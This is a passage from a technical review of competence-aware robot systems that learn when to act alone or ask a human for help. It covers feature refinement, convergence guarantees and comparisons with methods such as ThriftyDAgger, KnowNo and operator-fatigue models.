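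A few unlucky signals can also make a state look indiscriminate. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich and colleagues required at least 30 visits before the robot could flag a state. A year later, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, in *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, replaced this minimum with a probability test, which checks how likely the records would be if the person had one correct answer and gave it at least 95 per cent of the time, for example. Such a person would give at least one wrong answer in two visits about one time in ten, so the robot should not conclude much from a single refusal. At least four wrong answers in ten visits would happen only about one time in 1,000, which suggests that something is missing. (The algorithm flags a state when this probability is low. The accompanying text has the inequality the wrong way round.)

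Next, the robot picks one indiscriminate state and ranks the inactive features, or sets of them, by how well they might explain the feedback. The 2020 version used the correlation between each feature and the feedback signals. The later versions use a standard method for selecting features that are informative about the feedback but do not duplicate one another. Some features are useful only in combination, so the robot may have to test pairs or larger sets. With 10 inactive features, there are 45 pairs and 120 sets of three.

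For each candidate, the robot retrains its feedback profile on part of its records. It then compares how well the retrained profiles predict the feedback in the rest. Basich and colleagues score the predictions with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. Plain accuracy would be misleading when one response is much more common than the other. If a person approves 95 per cent of requests, a model that always predicts approval is 95 per cent accurate but has learned nothing about when the person refuses.

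Finally, the best candidate must pass a validation step. In the 2021 experiments, the new profile had to score above 0.5 and at least 0.05 higher than the old one. In the 2022 experiments, it had to score above zero and improve on the old profile by at least 0.2. If the opening mechanism passes, the planner replaces "closed door" with "closed push door" and "closed pull door", recomputes its predictions from the existing records and makes a new plan. The robot can repeat this process as it gets more feedback.

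### Why the robot's own action model can stay the same

The robot's model of its own actions may predict that it can open any door, though it cannot open pull doors. Refinement does not correct this error. If the person refuses the attempt, the robot stays where it is. If the person opens the door, the robot uses its model of what the person does. The error therefore never affects the outcome, as long as the person always stops the robot from trying to open pull doors.

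For this to work, Basich and colleagues assume that the action model is accurate enough wherever the person would let the robot act alone, and that the person understands the robot well enough to prevent actions it cannot carry out. If the person mistakenly approves an attempt to open a pull door, the planner still expects the attempt to succeed and may plan to try again. The researchers suggest that when these assumptions fail, designers could use the discovered feature to guide corrections to the action model, for example in a software update.

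Features that change during a trip add a further complication. A push door stays a push door, but a vehicle behind the car may turn off at the next intersection. To plan ahead, the car's model would need to include the probability of that. Basich and colleagues deliberately left such changes out of the model in their navigation simulation, so the car could react to a vehicle behind it but could not predict whether one would be there later.

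### What the guarantee covers

Basich and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the robot eventually has no indiscriminate states left. The robot must record every feature the person uses, the person must be consistent, and the robot must keep receiving feedback on every action in every state.

The proof is by contradiction. If an indiscriminate state remains after a lot of feedback, the model must lack some feature that the person uses. Adding that feature would improve the robot's predictions, so the algorithm adds it. The algorithm can do this only finitely many times because the number of features is finite. Once the model has all the relevant features, its predictions approach the person's true responses, as in the earlier convergence proof.

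However, the proof assumes that a relevant feature will pass validation. Suppose the robot has 1,000 validation records, including 200 refusals, and predicts everything correctly except five refusals at a rare type of door. Its Matthews score is already about 0.98. A feature that explained all five errors would raise the score by less than 0.02, so it would fail both the 2021 and 2022 tests. Under the 2022 rule, no feature can pass once the score is above 0.8, because the maximum is 1. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that strict validation may miss features that affect only a few states.

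A robot can also have no indiscriminate states and still be missing an important feature. In the ambulance example, the driver overrides the car only 0.2 per cent of the time, so the car predicts with 99.8 per cent confidence that nobody will intervene. The method would not flag that state, even though the car's sensors might easily detect a siren.

### Can a clear state become unclear?

Basich and colleagues claim in the 2021 and 2022 papers that adding a feature can never make a clear state indiscriminate. They reason that the new feature either leaves the state unchanged or divides it, in which case the original state no longer exists. This is literally true, but the new states may be indiscriminate.

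Suppose the robot already distinguishes push doors from pull doors, and the person approves 95 per cent of its attempts at push doors. With a slack of 0.1, this state is clear. Problems with another kind of door then lead the robot to add weight to its model. The push doors turn out to consist of two groups:

$$0.95 = 0.9\times 1 + 0.1\times 0.5$$

Nine in ten push doors are light, and the person always approves the robot's attempts to open them. The rest are heavy, and the person approves only half of those attempts, so "heavy push door" is a new indiscriminate state. The person may still be consistent, refusing only the heavy doors that open onto a staircase, which is a second feature the robot does not yet use.

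More generally, the original state's approval rate is the weighted average of the rates in the new states. Unless the new rates are all equal, at least one is lower than the original and may fall below the threshold.

In this example, the new indiscriminate state is progress because it shows which doors the robot still does not understand. Before the split, the refusals at heavy doors looked like ordinary human error. The 2020 version by Basich and colleagues allowed a new feature only if clear states stayed clear, so the robot would have had to reject weight as a feature. The later papers' claim is therefore misleading as a promise of steady improvement, but the proof that indiscriminate states eventually disappear does not depend on it.

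### Results with simulated people and a small robot

Basich and colleagues tested the method on the campus delivery robot and included some misleading features. In one building, for example, a door's colour always matched its size, but the person cared only about the size. Over 200 random deliveries, the robot added the four features that mattered: door size, opening mechanism, visibility at crosswalks and time of day. Time of day stood in for pedestrian traffic, which the robot could not measure.

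The robot with refinement ended up using the right level of autonomy in roughly 100 per cent of all states, while the robot without it stayed near its starting figure of about 93 per cent. The starting figure was high because most states had no door or crosswalk, so the small gain covers most of the states where the robot had anything to learn.

An earlier test with a single repeated delivery shows how much the method depends on varied experience. The standard robot used the right level in fewer than 40 per cent of the states it had visited, more than 40 points below the robot with refinement. The robot with refinement still did not identify any missing feature for crosswalks, because its route included only one crosswalk and it had no others to compare.

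The group also ran the door example on a TurtleBot3, a small mobile robot. The robot first took the shortest path and had to ask for help at a pull door. After adding door type to its model, it avoided that door but still tried another pull door nearby, because it had not yet learned whether the person objected to all pull doors or only to the first one. After another refusal, it took a longer path that used only push doors. The paper reports no repeated trials or signal counts for this demonstration.

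For the parked truck problem, Basich and colleagues simulated three drivers with additional reasons for taking over.

| Driver | When the driver takes over |
|---|---|
| Cautious | In snow, or in rain at night |
| Conscientious | When the car stops with a vehicle behind it, or edges out after getting stuck there |
| Rushed | When the car stops, gets stuck waiting, or has priority but does not go |

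The car had four inactive features to choose from: the weather, the time of day (day or night), whether a vehicle was behind it, and whether it had been waiting. With refinement, it reached level-optimality at or near 100 per cent in the states it visited on each trip. This took fewer than 50 signals with each driver.

Without refinement, the car often relied on human control in much of the state space. This was right in some conditions, such as snow with the cautious driver, but wrong in others. Once the car handed over control, it received no more feedback about its own driving, so it could not discover the error.

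In the navigation simulation, the car with refinement also reached 100 per cent in the states it visited and needed far fewer signals, with both a cautious and a conscientious driver. It added only features that the simulated drivers used.

These tests favour the method because the car had at most six inactive features to search, and these included everything the drivers reacted to. A real vehicle records far more, much of it as raw images. Basich and colleagues left the search for features in raw sensor data to later work.

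### More states and less data for each

The truck simulation started with 50 states. Adding three kinds of weather and two times of day raises that to 300, and adding all four inactive features raises it to 1,200. The number of combinations of states, actions and levels of autonomy rises from 1,350 to 32,400.

Each new state also has fewer records. If a robot has 30 records for a state and divides it into six by weather and time of day, the new states have five records each on average, and a rare one such as snow at night may have none. The feedback profile can still generalize between them, but it may then again apply an approval from one state to another where the person would refuse.

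A long list of inactive features makes coincidences more likely. Suppose the robot has ten records for a door, with six approvals and four refusals. An irrelevant yes-or-no feature that varies like a fair coin has a 1 in 512 chance of matching the answers exactly or being their exact opposite. With 1,000 such features, about two are expected to do so. After 30 records, an exact match by chance is almost impossible, which is a good reason to require a minimum number of visits. But more records do not help the robot separate features that are correlated, such as colour and size in a building where all the heavy doors are red.

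The papers also do not specify what happens to existing permissions when the robot divides a state. If a person has let the robot open doors alone and the robot later distinguishes light doors from heavy ones, both new states could inherit the permission. The person might never have granted it for heavy doors, in which case the system would no longer be level-safe. Designers could avoid this by having the robot ask again for each new state.

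### Learning a person's prejudice

The cautious driver takes over in snow, although Basich and colleagues designed the simulations so that weather doesn't affect the car. With refinement, the car learns to hand over control in snow. This counts as a success because competence depends on how the person responds, even though the limit the car learned comes from the driver's trust rather than the car's own ability.

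For a private car this may be acceptable, since the driver is entitled to feel comfortable. It is worse when the person's reasons are unfair to somebody else. Suppose an operator refuses to let a delivery robot work alone in one neighbourhood because of who lives there. If the robot's model does not include the neighbourhood, the refusals look random. When the robot refines its model, it adds the neighbourhood because that feature predicts the refusals well. The robot may then avoid the area or wait for help there, so residents get slower deliveries.

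The algorithm cannot distinguish a refusal based on the neighbourhood from one based on steep pavements, because both are consistent and predictable. Removing the neighbourhood from the list of features may not be enough, since the robot could use a substitute such as street width. A person could instead review each new feature before the robot uses it. The validation step allows extra requirements like this, but the process would no longer be fully automatic.

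### When the robot does not record the missing feature

Refinement can only select from features the robot already records. If the person reacts to something else, the robot may find a substitute that works only in some situations. For example, time of day is a reasonable guide to pedestrian traffic on a campus during term, but probably a poor one during the holidays. The missing feature may also be the person's own condition, as with the busy drone operator that Mahmud and colleagues simulated.

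Robots that learn people's preferences have a similar problem. They estimate how much weight a person gives to each feature of a task, which cannot work if the relevant feature is missing. Some methods address this by getting more information from the person. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method in which the person demonstrates the missing feature. For example, to teach a robot not to move over a laptop, the person shows it a few movements that start above the laptop and move away. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses language to specify new features, on the grounds that designers often cannot list all the relevant ones before deployment.

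Other methods look for features that the robot already has but has learned too little about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot asks the person for feedback on these features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to correct the robot's initial estimates and to direct the person's attention when they compare options.

These methods take more of the person's time than refinement does, but they can use information that approvals and refusals do not contain. If the delivery robot can recognize a pull door and understand a sentence about it, one explanation could replace dozens of refusals.

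## How do other methods decide when a robot should ask for help?

A competence-aware planner chooses how much help to use by predicting how a person will respond. Most other methods instead have the robot ask for help when it has often failed from similar starting points, when the situation looks new or risky, or when several actions still seem plausible. Many also use the help to make the robot better at its task, which a competence-aware planner does not do.

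### Choosing who does the whole task

*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2023) describes a robot that decides before each attempt at a task whether a person will steer it by remote control or one of its own controllers will run. That choice holds for the whole attempt. The work dates from 2020.

A human demonstration has a cost c_d, and a failure has a cost c_f, which stands for the time somebody needs to rescue the robot. In most of the experiments these were 1 and 5. For each controller, the robot estimates the chance of success p̂ from earlier outcomes, giving more weight to attempts that passed through similar states. It also computes the standard deviation σ̂ of that estimate. It then picks the controller with the lowest value of

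$$\hat c=(1-\hat p-\alpha\hat\sigma)\,c_f+\begin{cases}c_d & \text{if the human steers}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Rigter and colleagues assume that the human always succeeds, so the cost of human control is exactly 1. A robot with no uncertainty in its estimates would therefore act alone whenever its chance of success was above 80 per cent.

The term with α makes a robot more likely to act alone when it is uncertain. Before the first attempt, p̂ is 0.8 and σ̂ is 0.35, so with α set to 1, acting alone has an estimated cost of −0.75 and the robot tries. One recorded failure at the same starting position lowers p̂ to about 0.19 and raises the estimated cost to about 2.8, so the robot asks for a demonstration next time. This optimism suits a robot that gets stuck in a doorway and needs a push, but it would be a bad rule for a car in the oncoming lane.

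The robot trains one of its controllers on the demonstrations and by trial and error. Because that controller keeps changing, the robot estimates its chance of success using only outcomes from the last 50 attempts. A failure eventually stops counting, the estimate moves back towards its optimistic starting value, and the robot tries the controller again. A competence-aware car that has started handing over a manoeuvre may never try it alone again.

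In a simulated task of pushing a block along a table, the new method had a total cost of 758 to 820 over 1,200 attempts, depending on α. Collecting all the demonstrations first and then letting the robot practise had a total cost of at least 934. In a simpler navigation task, collecting 130 demonstrations first did slightly better than the new method, with a total cost of 349 against 358.

On a real robot that had to drive through a partly closed door, both approaches used 142 demonstrations in 400 attempts. The new method had 60 failures and a total cost of 442, compared with 75 failures and a total cost of 517 for demonstrations first. Each was run only once, so chance could explain the difference. The total would have been only 400 if a person had steered every attempt, so learning had not reduced the cost by the end of the experiment, although it did in both simulations with the best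 settings.

Basich and colleagues note that this kind of help is all or nothing and stays fixed for the whole attempt, whereas their planner can change the level of autonomy at every step. But Rigter and colleagues use outcomes that measure technical ability directly, so a nervous operator cannot hold the robot back, but the robot also cannot learn about a law or a danger that never causes a failure.

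A more recent method considers later consequences and the possibility that help does no good. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a tunnel-exploring robot on records of 134 simulated missions. At each moment the robot either carries on alone or asks for help from a remote operator, who can give it a new point to drive to. A neural network estimates the long-run reward of each choice. During training, the network also predicts how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after an intervention.

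The reward is +1 for a step that explores new ground and −1 for one that does not. A request that leads to an intervention and then to progress earns between 6 and 11. Jiang and colleagues compared the method with a contextual bandit, which learns from the same data but ignores later steps, and with a fixed rule that raises an alarm when the robot moves less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. They report more efficient exploration and fewer unnecessary alerts, including in a study with people and a physical robot. However, the reward subtracts nothing for the operator's time when help is followed by progress, so it encourages the robot to ask even where it would have got through alone. The human cost in a competence-aware system would discourage such requests.

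### Handing over when a situation looks new or risky

In imitation learning, a robot learns to copy human demonstrations. Small errors can take it into situations that no demonstration covered, where it makes larger errors. DAgger, a 2011 method, addresses this by having an expert say what to do in the situations the robot reaches, and adding the answers to the training data.

Later versions let the expert take control, and they differ in who decides when. In HG-DAgger the expert decides, so they must watch all the time. In SafeDAgger the robot hands over control when it predicts that its action would differ too much from the expert's. LazyDAgger adds a stricter condition for handing control back, so that control switches less often. EnsembleDAgger trains several policies and uses their disagreement as a sign that a situation is new.

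Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, argue that novelty alone is not enough, because a familiar step can still demand great precision. Lowering a ring over a peg is an example. A difference from the human's action is also a poor warning, since it hardly matters while the gripper is moving through empty space. Their robot hands over if either of two scores is too high:

$$\text{Novelty}(s)>\delta \quad\text{or}\quad \text{Risk}(s,a)>\beta$$

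Novelty is the variance among the actions that several separately trained policies propose. Risk is 1 minus a learned estimate of the chance of reaching the goal. This estimate discounts goals that are further away. To get control back, the robot must propose an action close to the human's, and its risk must be below the median of its past risk scores.

The supervisor sets a budget instead of choosing thresholds. With a budget of 1 per cent, each threshold is the score that only 1 per cent of the robot's past states exceed. After 10,000 steps, for example, the risk threshold is roughly the hundredth-highest risk score so far.

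A budget is easier to choose than a risk score, but it makes the robot's requests depend on its own history, so a robot whose worst moments are harmless asks about as often as one whose worst moments are dangerous. A competence-aware planner would ask more in the second case if its costs reflected the danger. The novelty and risk thresholds also have separate budgets of 1 per cent each. In the main experiment, novelty triggered a handover on 1.15 per cent of steps and risk on 0.79 per cent, for a total close to twice the budget for one threshold.

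The task in that experiment was to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder in simulation.

| Method | Who starts a takeover | Human actions per training episode | Success alone after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | Nobody | None | 24% |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | Human | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 43.6 | 73% |

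ThriftyDAgger's takeovers lasted longer, so its robot got more than twice as much human control per episode as HG-DAgger's. This extra help may explain some of its advantage. But a version without the novelty test also received a lot of human control, 35.1 actions per episode, and succeeded only 49 per cent of the time, so the amount of help does not explain all of the advantage.

In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with LazyDAgger, and participants found 33 pairs of cards instead of 21. With HG-DAgger, participants watched the robots continuously and had no card game, but the robots still completed only 5.1 tasks. This is good evidence that the robots should start the requests when one person supervises several of them. The test on a physical surgical robot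 is much weaker evidence, since ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger in 10.

### Large robot policies trained on corrections

The policies in those experiments were small networks trained for a single task. Newer robots often use *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Several groups now train these models on human takeovers.

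In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence trained a robot policy on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections by experts who took over by remote control. A second network learned to predict how many steps remained until the task succeeded, and the researchers labelled each action by whether it did better than predicted. The policy trained on both good and bad actions, with the label as an extra input, so that it could produce better actions when deployed.

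On some of the hardest tasks, the training more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. No published work on competence-aware systems has demonstrated anything close to this on real hardware. But the expert decides when to take over, so the training doesn't teach the robot when to ask for help.

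In *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the robot asks an expert to take over when its model's internal signals differ from those in successful demonstrations by more than a threshold. It adjusts this threshold after each takeover. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the request came too late, so the robot lowers the threshold. If the expert does what the robot would have done anyway, the request came too early, so the robot raises it.

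They also measured how much timing matters by having the expert take over at six fixed moments in a simulated drawer task and retraining the robot on the same number of expert actions each time. Success after training was 42 per cent when the expert took over immediately and 78 per cent when the expert did so at step 80. An early takeover uses up much of the training data on movements the robot can already make. TimelyDAgger led to the highest success rate in 13 of 15 combinations of task and model.

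A program acted as the expert in these simulations, and Zhao and colleagues assumed that it could finish the task from wherever it took over, so a late request never ended in an accident. The best moment to collect training data may be later than the safest moment to hand over, and a car would need to hand over at the safest moment. The method also did better in tests on a physical robot, but those results come from selected sequences of 30 consecutive trials.

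Human corrections vary in quality, especially when a robot is hard to control. On humanoid robots, interventions can be hesitant, inefficient or even wrong, so *ROVE* (2026) learns to estimate how valuable each action was, and the robot does not have to copy all of them. *BEE* (2026) predicts how a person would correct each part of a movement. The robot follows the corrections closely where they are consistent and has more freedom where they vary. A competence-aware system also receives inconsistent feedback, but it can learn only from approvals and overrides.

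A robot also needs an effective response once an alarm is raised. *Body and Soul* (2026) reports that Soddy and colleagues could predict the failures of one robot policy early, but none of the four interventions they tried reliably improved its success. *Body and Soul* also identifies recovery after the alarm as the bottleneck. A competence-aware planner at least models what happens after the human takes over, although it assumes that a late takeover works as well as an early one.

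### Asking when several actions remain plausible

Robots that use a language model to plan can choose a wrong action with great confidence, especially when the instruction is ambiguous. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave may pick the metal one.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called KnowNo. A language model lists four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. KnowNo uses a technique called *conformal prediction* to check these probabilities against examples with known answers, rather than trusting them as they are.

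The designers collect N example situations and mark the correct option in each. The score of an example is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means that the model did badly. They then choose an acceptable error rate ε and find a cut-off:

$$\hat q=\text{the }\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil\text{-th smallest score}$$

In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q̂. If only one option is left, the robot takes it. Otherwise it shows the options to a person, who chooses.

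Suppose that in nine situations the model gave the correct option probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.10. For an error rate of 20 per cent, the cut-off is the eighth-smallest score, because 10 × 0.8 = 8. That score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.35. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.40, the robot keeps both and asks for help. If a clearer instruction changes these to 0.85 and 0.11, the robot keeps only the plastic bowl and acts alone. With an error rate of 10 per cent, the cut-off would be the ninth-smallest score, and the robot would keep any option with a probability of at least 0.10. It would then ask for help even after the clearer instruction.

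The method works because the score of a new situation of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten scores. It therefore has at least an 80 per cent chance of being no higher than the eighth, and when it is, the options the robot keeps include the correct one. This holds however bad the language model is, but a worse model leads to more questions. In one of the tests by Ren and colleagues, a planner that used GPT-3.5 asked for help in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for the main model.

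The 80 per cent is an average over possible sets of examples, so a particular set may give a lower rate. With nine examples, about one set in 100 would give a true rate below 46 per cent. With 400 examples and a target of 85 per cent, about one set in 100 would give a true rate below about 81 per cent. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and made the cut-off slightly stricter to allow for this. Labelling the examples took an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps. The score of a task with several steps comes from the correct step with the lowest confidence.

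The guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same mix as the examples, the text that the model receives describes the scene correctly, the person answers faithfully, and the robot can carry out the step it chooses. The last condition was not always met in a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The target was 85 per cent, and the robot had the right plan in 87 per cent of cases but completed only 76 per cent of the tasks.

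The target also doesn't account for which tasks go wrong. If 5 per cent of instructions involve a fire hazard, a robot could get all of them wrong and still meet a target of 85 per cent. KnowNo uses the same cut-off for a metal bowl in a microwave as for a block on the wrong side of a plate, whereas a planner that weighs how bad each mistake would be can take more care over the bowl.

In the kitchen, KnowNo asked for help in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent for a simpler rule with the same planning success. Without help, the robot had the right plan 62 per cent of the time. When sorting toy food, the robot needed help at some point in 92 per cent of trials. Ren and colleagues deliberately made these instructions ambiguous, so the figures do not show how often such a robot would interrupt someone at home.

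### Language-model planners that choose between kinds of help

Later work has tried to make robots ask fewer questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to account for the calibration step, so that the robot keeps fewer options and asks less often. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) treats asking as another action that the robot learns by trial and error. A second language model, which has access to information hidden from the robot, rewards useful actions and questions.

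The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes other planners that separate ambiguous instructions from difficult tasks. The two problems call for different kinds of help. Asking a question can settle which hole a block should go in, but it does not help a robot that cannot get the block into either hole.

The robot in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) generates ten possible movements and predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes these results in words. The model then selects the descriptions that match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If one movement remains after calibration, the robot acts. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide the arm by remote control and learns a correction to its policy from what the person does.

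This removes KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan, but the guarantee now depends on accurate descriptions of the predicted results. To maintain the guarantee, Yuan and colleagues also have to recalibrate after the robot learns from corrections, because its movements change and the old calibration no longer fits.

When a real arm placed a cup in a bin, human intervention took up 6 per cent of each attempt on average, compared with 10 per cent for HG-DAgger and 16 per cent for EnsembleDAgger. When the arm inserted a block, the figures were 5, 6 and 26 per cent. The measure counts each question and its answer as one step of the robot's movement. This favours a method that replaces takeovers with questions, so the one-point advantage over HG-DAgger in the block task means little.

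### What planning over levels still adds

| Method | Learns from | Plans ahead for help? | Forms of help | Guarantee | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence-aware planner (Basich and colleagues) | Approvals, refusals, overrides | Yes | Usually approval, supervision and full control | Right level in the limit | Near 100% level-optimality in visited states, simulated |
| Controller selection (Rigter and colleagues) | Successes, failures, demonstrations | No | Full control | None | Cost of 442 against 517, real robot |
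| ThriftyDAgger (Hoque and colleagues) | Demonstrations, takeovers | No | Takeover | None; a target rate of requests | 73% success against 57%, simulated |
| KnowNo (Ren and colleagues) | Labelled examples | No | Choice from a list | Chosen success rate, under conditions | Help in 67% of cases against 81%, real robot |

Of the four methods, only the competence-aware planner can change its route to avoid needing help. A ThriftyDAgger robot that meets three hard doors asks for help three times, even if an easy corridor leads to the same room. Jiang and colleagues partly address this with a robot that weighs the later effects of a request, but it decides only whether to ask, and a separate system chooses where it goes.

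The other methods also differ in supervision, since a person is mostly either in control or absent, apart from answering questions from language-model planners. None has a step in which the robot acts while a person watches and then, through gated exploration, asks for permission to act unsupervised. That step matters most where a single failure is serious and learning from the robot's own failures is least acceptable.

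The newer methods are better than the competence-aware planner in other respects. The planner treats the robot's skill as fixed, so a robot that cannot open a door today will always need a person to open it, whereas the robots of Amin and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues learn from the help they get. Those robots also work from camera images, while a competence-aware planner needs designers to write out its states and transition probabilities. KnowNo's guarantee applies after an afternoon of labelling, but the convergence theorems for competence-aware systems give no guarantee after any particular number of signals.

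These approaches could work together. A large policy could carry out each action, a calibrated test could estimate whether the action will succeed, and a planner above them could choose the route and the level of autonomy. The planner would still need a list of situations so that it could record what people allow in each one, and the large policies do not supply that list.

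## What changes when operators differ, tire or are busy?

The original competence-aware system works with one human and predicts that person's responses without considering their condition. That may be good enough for a car and its owner on a short trip, but it is a poor fit for delivery vehicles that share a few remote operators, where the person who answers may be new to the job, tired, or busy with another vehicle.

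Costen, Rigter and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, criticized the 2020 model for assuming that the human driver is always perfect, so that handing over control is always safe. Mahmud and colleagues, who include two developers of the original framework, largely accepted this and added that the model has only one operator. The criticism is slightly overstated, because the equations can represent a human driver who sometimes fails, and Basich and colleagues simulated people who followed their own rules only 80 per cent of the time. But those lapses were random, and the planner could not represent an operator whose lapses all came at the end of a shift.

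### Choosing who takes control

Costen and colleagues propose a planner that chooses which operator has control at each step. The operators can include people and automatic controllers. Each has a hidden condition that affects how well they perform. The planner keeps a probability for each possible condition and updates it based on the results of the operator's work.

In their main example, a drone has to take a good photograph at each of four places. An alert human succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a tired human 30 per cent, and the drone by itself 60 per cent. The chance that an alert operator becomes tired during a task is

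$$1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^{1/n}$$

where n is the number of tasks after which the operator is as likely to be tired as alert. If n is 7, the chance is about 9 per cent per task. Operators in this model never recover.

Suppose the planner is 80 per cent sure that the operator is alert, and the operator then takes a bad photograph. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the operator was alert falls to

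$$\frac{0.8\times0.1}{0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.7}\approx 0.36$$

A good photograph would have raised the probability to about 0.92. The human is the better choice for the next photograph only if this probability is above one half, so a planner that looked only one step ahead would switch to the drone after a single bad result. It would then get no more evidence about the operator and never switch back. A competence-aware car can get stuck in the same way after a run of overrides.

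This approach needs no camera or other sensor to monitor the operator, but the planner detects fatigue only after the operator's work has suffered. That delay is acceptable for a photograph but not for a car in the oncoming lane.

In simulation, the drone used less petrol with this planner than with two planners that did not use results to estimate fatigue. The advantage was clearest when the assumptions about fatigue were wrong. With an assumed n of 7 and an operator who tired sooner, the drone used much more petrol under a planner with a fixed timetable for fatigue, but stayed close to the best possible under the one that learned from results. Costen and colleagues also tested the method on the computer game Angry Birds, with two programs of different skill in place of a human player, and neither test involved real people.

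### Competence that depends on who is available

The planner from Costen and colleagues has no verified or supervised autonomy, since one operator has full control at each step. Mahmud and colleagues combined changing operators with levels of autonomy in the *contextual competence-aware system*. It adds the operators to the planner's description of the situation:

$$\bar S=S_H\times S\times L,\qquad S_H=\Theta_H^{\,N}\times\Theta_C$$

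S is the situation on the road and L is the last level of autonomy, as before. Θ_H is the set of conditions an operator can be in, such as busy or tired, and N is the number of operators. Θ_C is the context they share, such as the weather or how many other vehicles need help. Connection quality can be part of either an operator's condition or the shared context.

The feedback profile, the cost to the human and the predicted results of human control now all depend on S_H. Another function, T_H, gives the probability of each change in the operators and their context. These probabilities can depend on what the vehicle does. For example, entering a dangerous area may trigger an alert that makes an operator drop other work. Using T_H, the planner can choose actions so that the vehicle needs help when the right person is likely to be free.

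The definition of competence is the same, but the best level of autonomy can now change from minute to minute. For a difficult turn, it may be human control when a skilled operator is free, and verified autonomy when the one available operator has a poor connection and can only approve or refuse. The convergence guarantees still hold, but each added operator multiplies the number of combinations the vehicle has to encounter. Ten operators with three possible conditions each have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, joint conditions for every situation on the road.

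Mahmud and colleagues also drop the assumption that a human can always rescue the vehicle. This is more realistic, but it removes the guarantee that the vehicle can finish its trip by handing over control. If every operator is busy, the vehicle needs somewhere safe to wait.

### An expert, an apprentice and an icy road

Mahmud and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that can go to a destination worth 100 or one worth 10. The route to the better destination crosses ice next to water. An expert operator can drive across the ice, but the robot or an apprentice would probably slide into the water. On each trip, the operator on duty is equally likely to be an expert or an apprentice.

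The original model cannot tell the two apart, so it learns a single success rate on ice of about 50 per cent. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that it always chooses the poorer destination. The two rewards alone don't lead to that conclusion, since an even chance of 100 is worth 50, which is more than a certain 10. It also depends on how bad it is to fall in. If that costs w, an attempt to cross is worth

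$$0.5\times100-0.5\,w=50-\frac{w}{2}$$

This is below 10 only if w is above 80. Mahmud and colleagues prohibit the robot from entering the water, which amounts to a very high w.

The table leaves out the cost of travel and of the operator's time.

| Planner | Expert on duty | Apprentice on duty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original competence-aware system | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Costen and colleagues, told who is on duty | 100; expert takes over early | 10 | 55 |
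| Contextual competence-aware system | 100; expert takes over later | 10 | 55 |

The last two planners differ only in how much of the expert's time they use. The planner from Costen and colleagues starts with the route the robot would take alone. That route leads to the poorer destination, so the expert has to take over where the two routes separate. The contextual planner plans the robot's route and the handover together, so the robot can drive further towards the ice by itself and leave less of the trip to the expert.

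### Simulated drones and delivery vehicles

Mahmud and colleagues first tested the contextual system on a version of the drone problem in which the operator also helps other drones. An available operator can give any kind of help. A partially available operator can check photographs, but having them take the photographs carries a larger penalty because other drones are waiting. A busy operator cannot help at all. Every planner in the table had correct information about the system's competence, so the differences in their results come from planning, not learning.

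| Planner | Mission reward | Human cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human does everything | 262.5 | 240.8 | 21.7 |
| Random choice of operator | 211.0 | 162.2 | 48.8 |
| Costen and colleagues, operator's condition visible | 285.8 | 178.4 | 107.4 |
| The same, with human cost included | 227.8 | 52.4 | 174.9 |
| Original competence-aware system | 260.0 | 143.7 | 116.0 |
| Contextual competence-aware system | 212.6 | 24.4 | 188.2 |

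The contextual system had the highest total because it used so little human time, not because it did the mission best. Much of the improvement is possible without it. Including human cost in the planner from Costen and colleagues raised that planner's total from 107 to 175. The contextual system's total is about 8 per cent higher than that, but this lead depends on the weight given to human effort. If human effort counted for about half as much and the plans stayed the same, the Costen planner with human cost included would have a slightly higher total.

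In the other test, a vehicle made deliveries on eight routes with help from two remote operators. A local operator had a reliable connection but was often busy when demand was high. A global operator was always available, but their connection could become unstable. With a stable connection, the global operator could drive in easy conditions and approve actions with a consistency of 0.8. With an unstable connection, they could only approve actions, with a consistency of 0.7. The vehicle had to hand over control in school and pedestrian zones.

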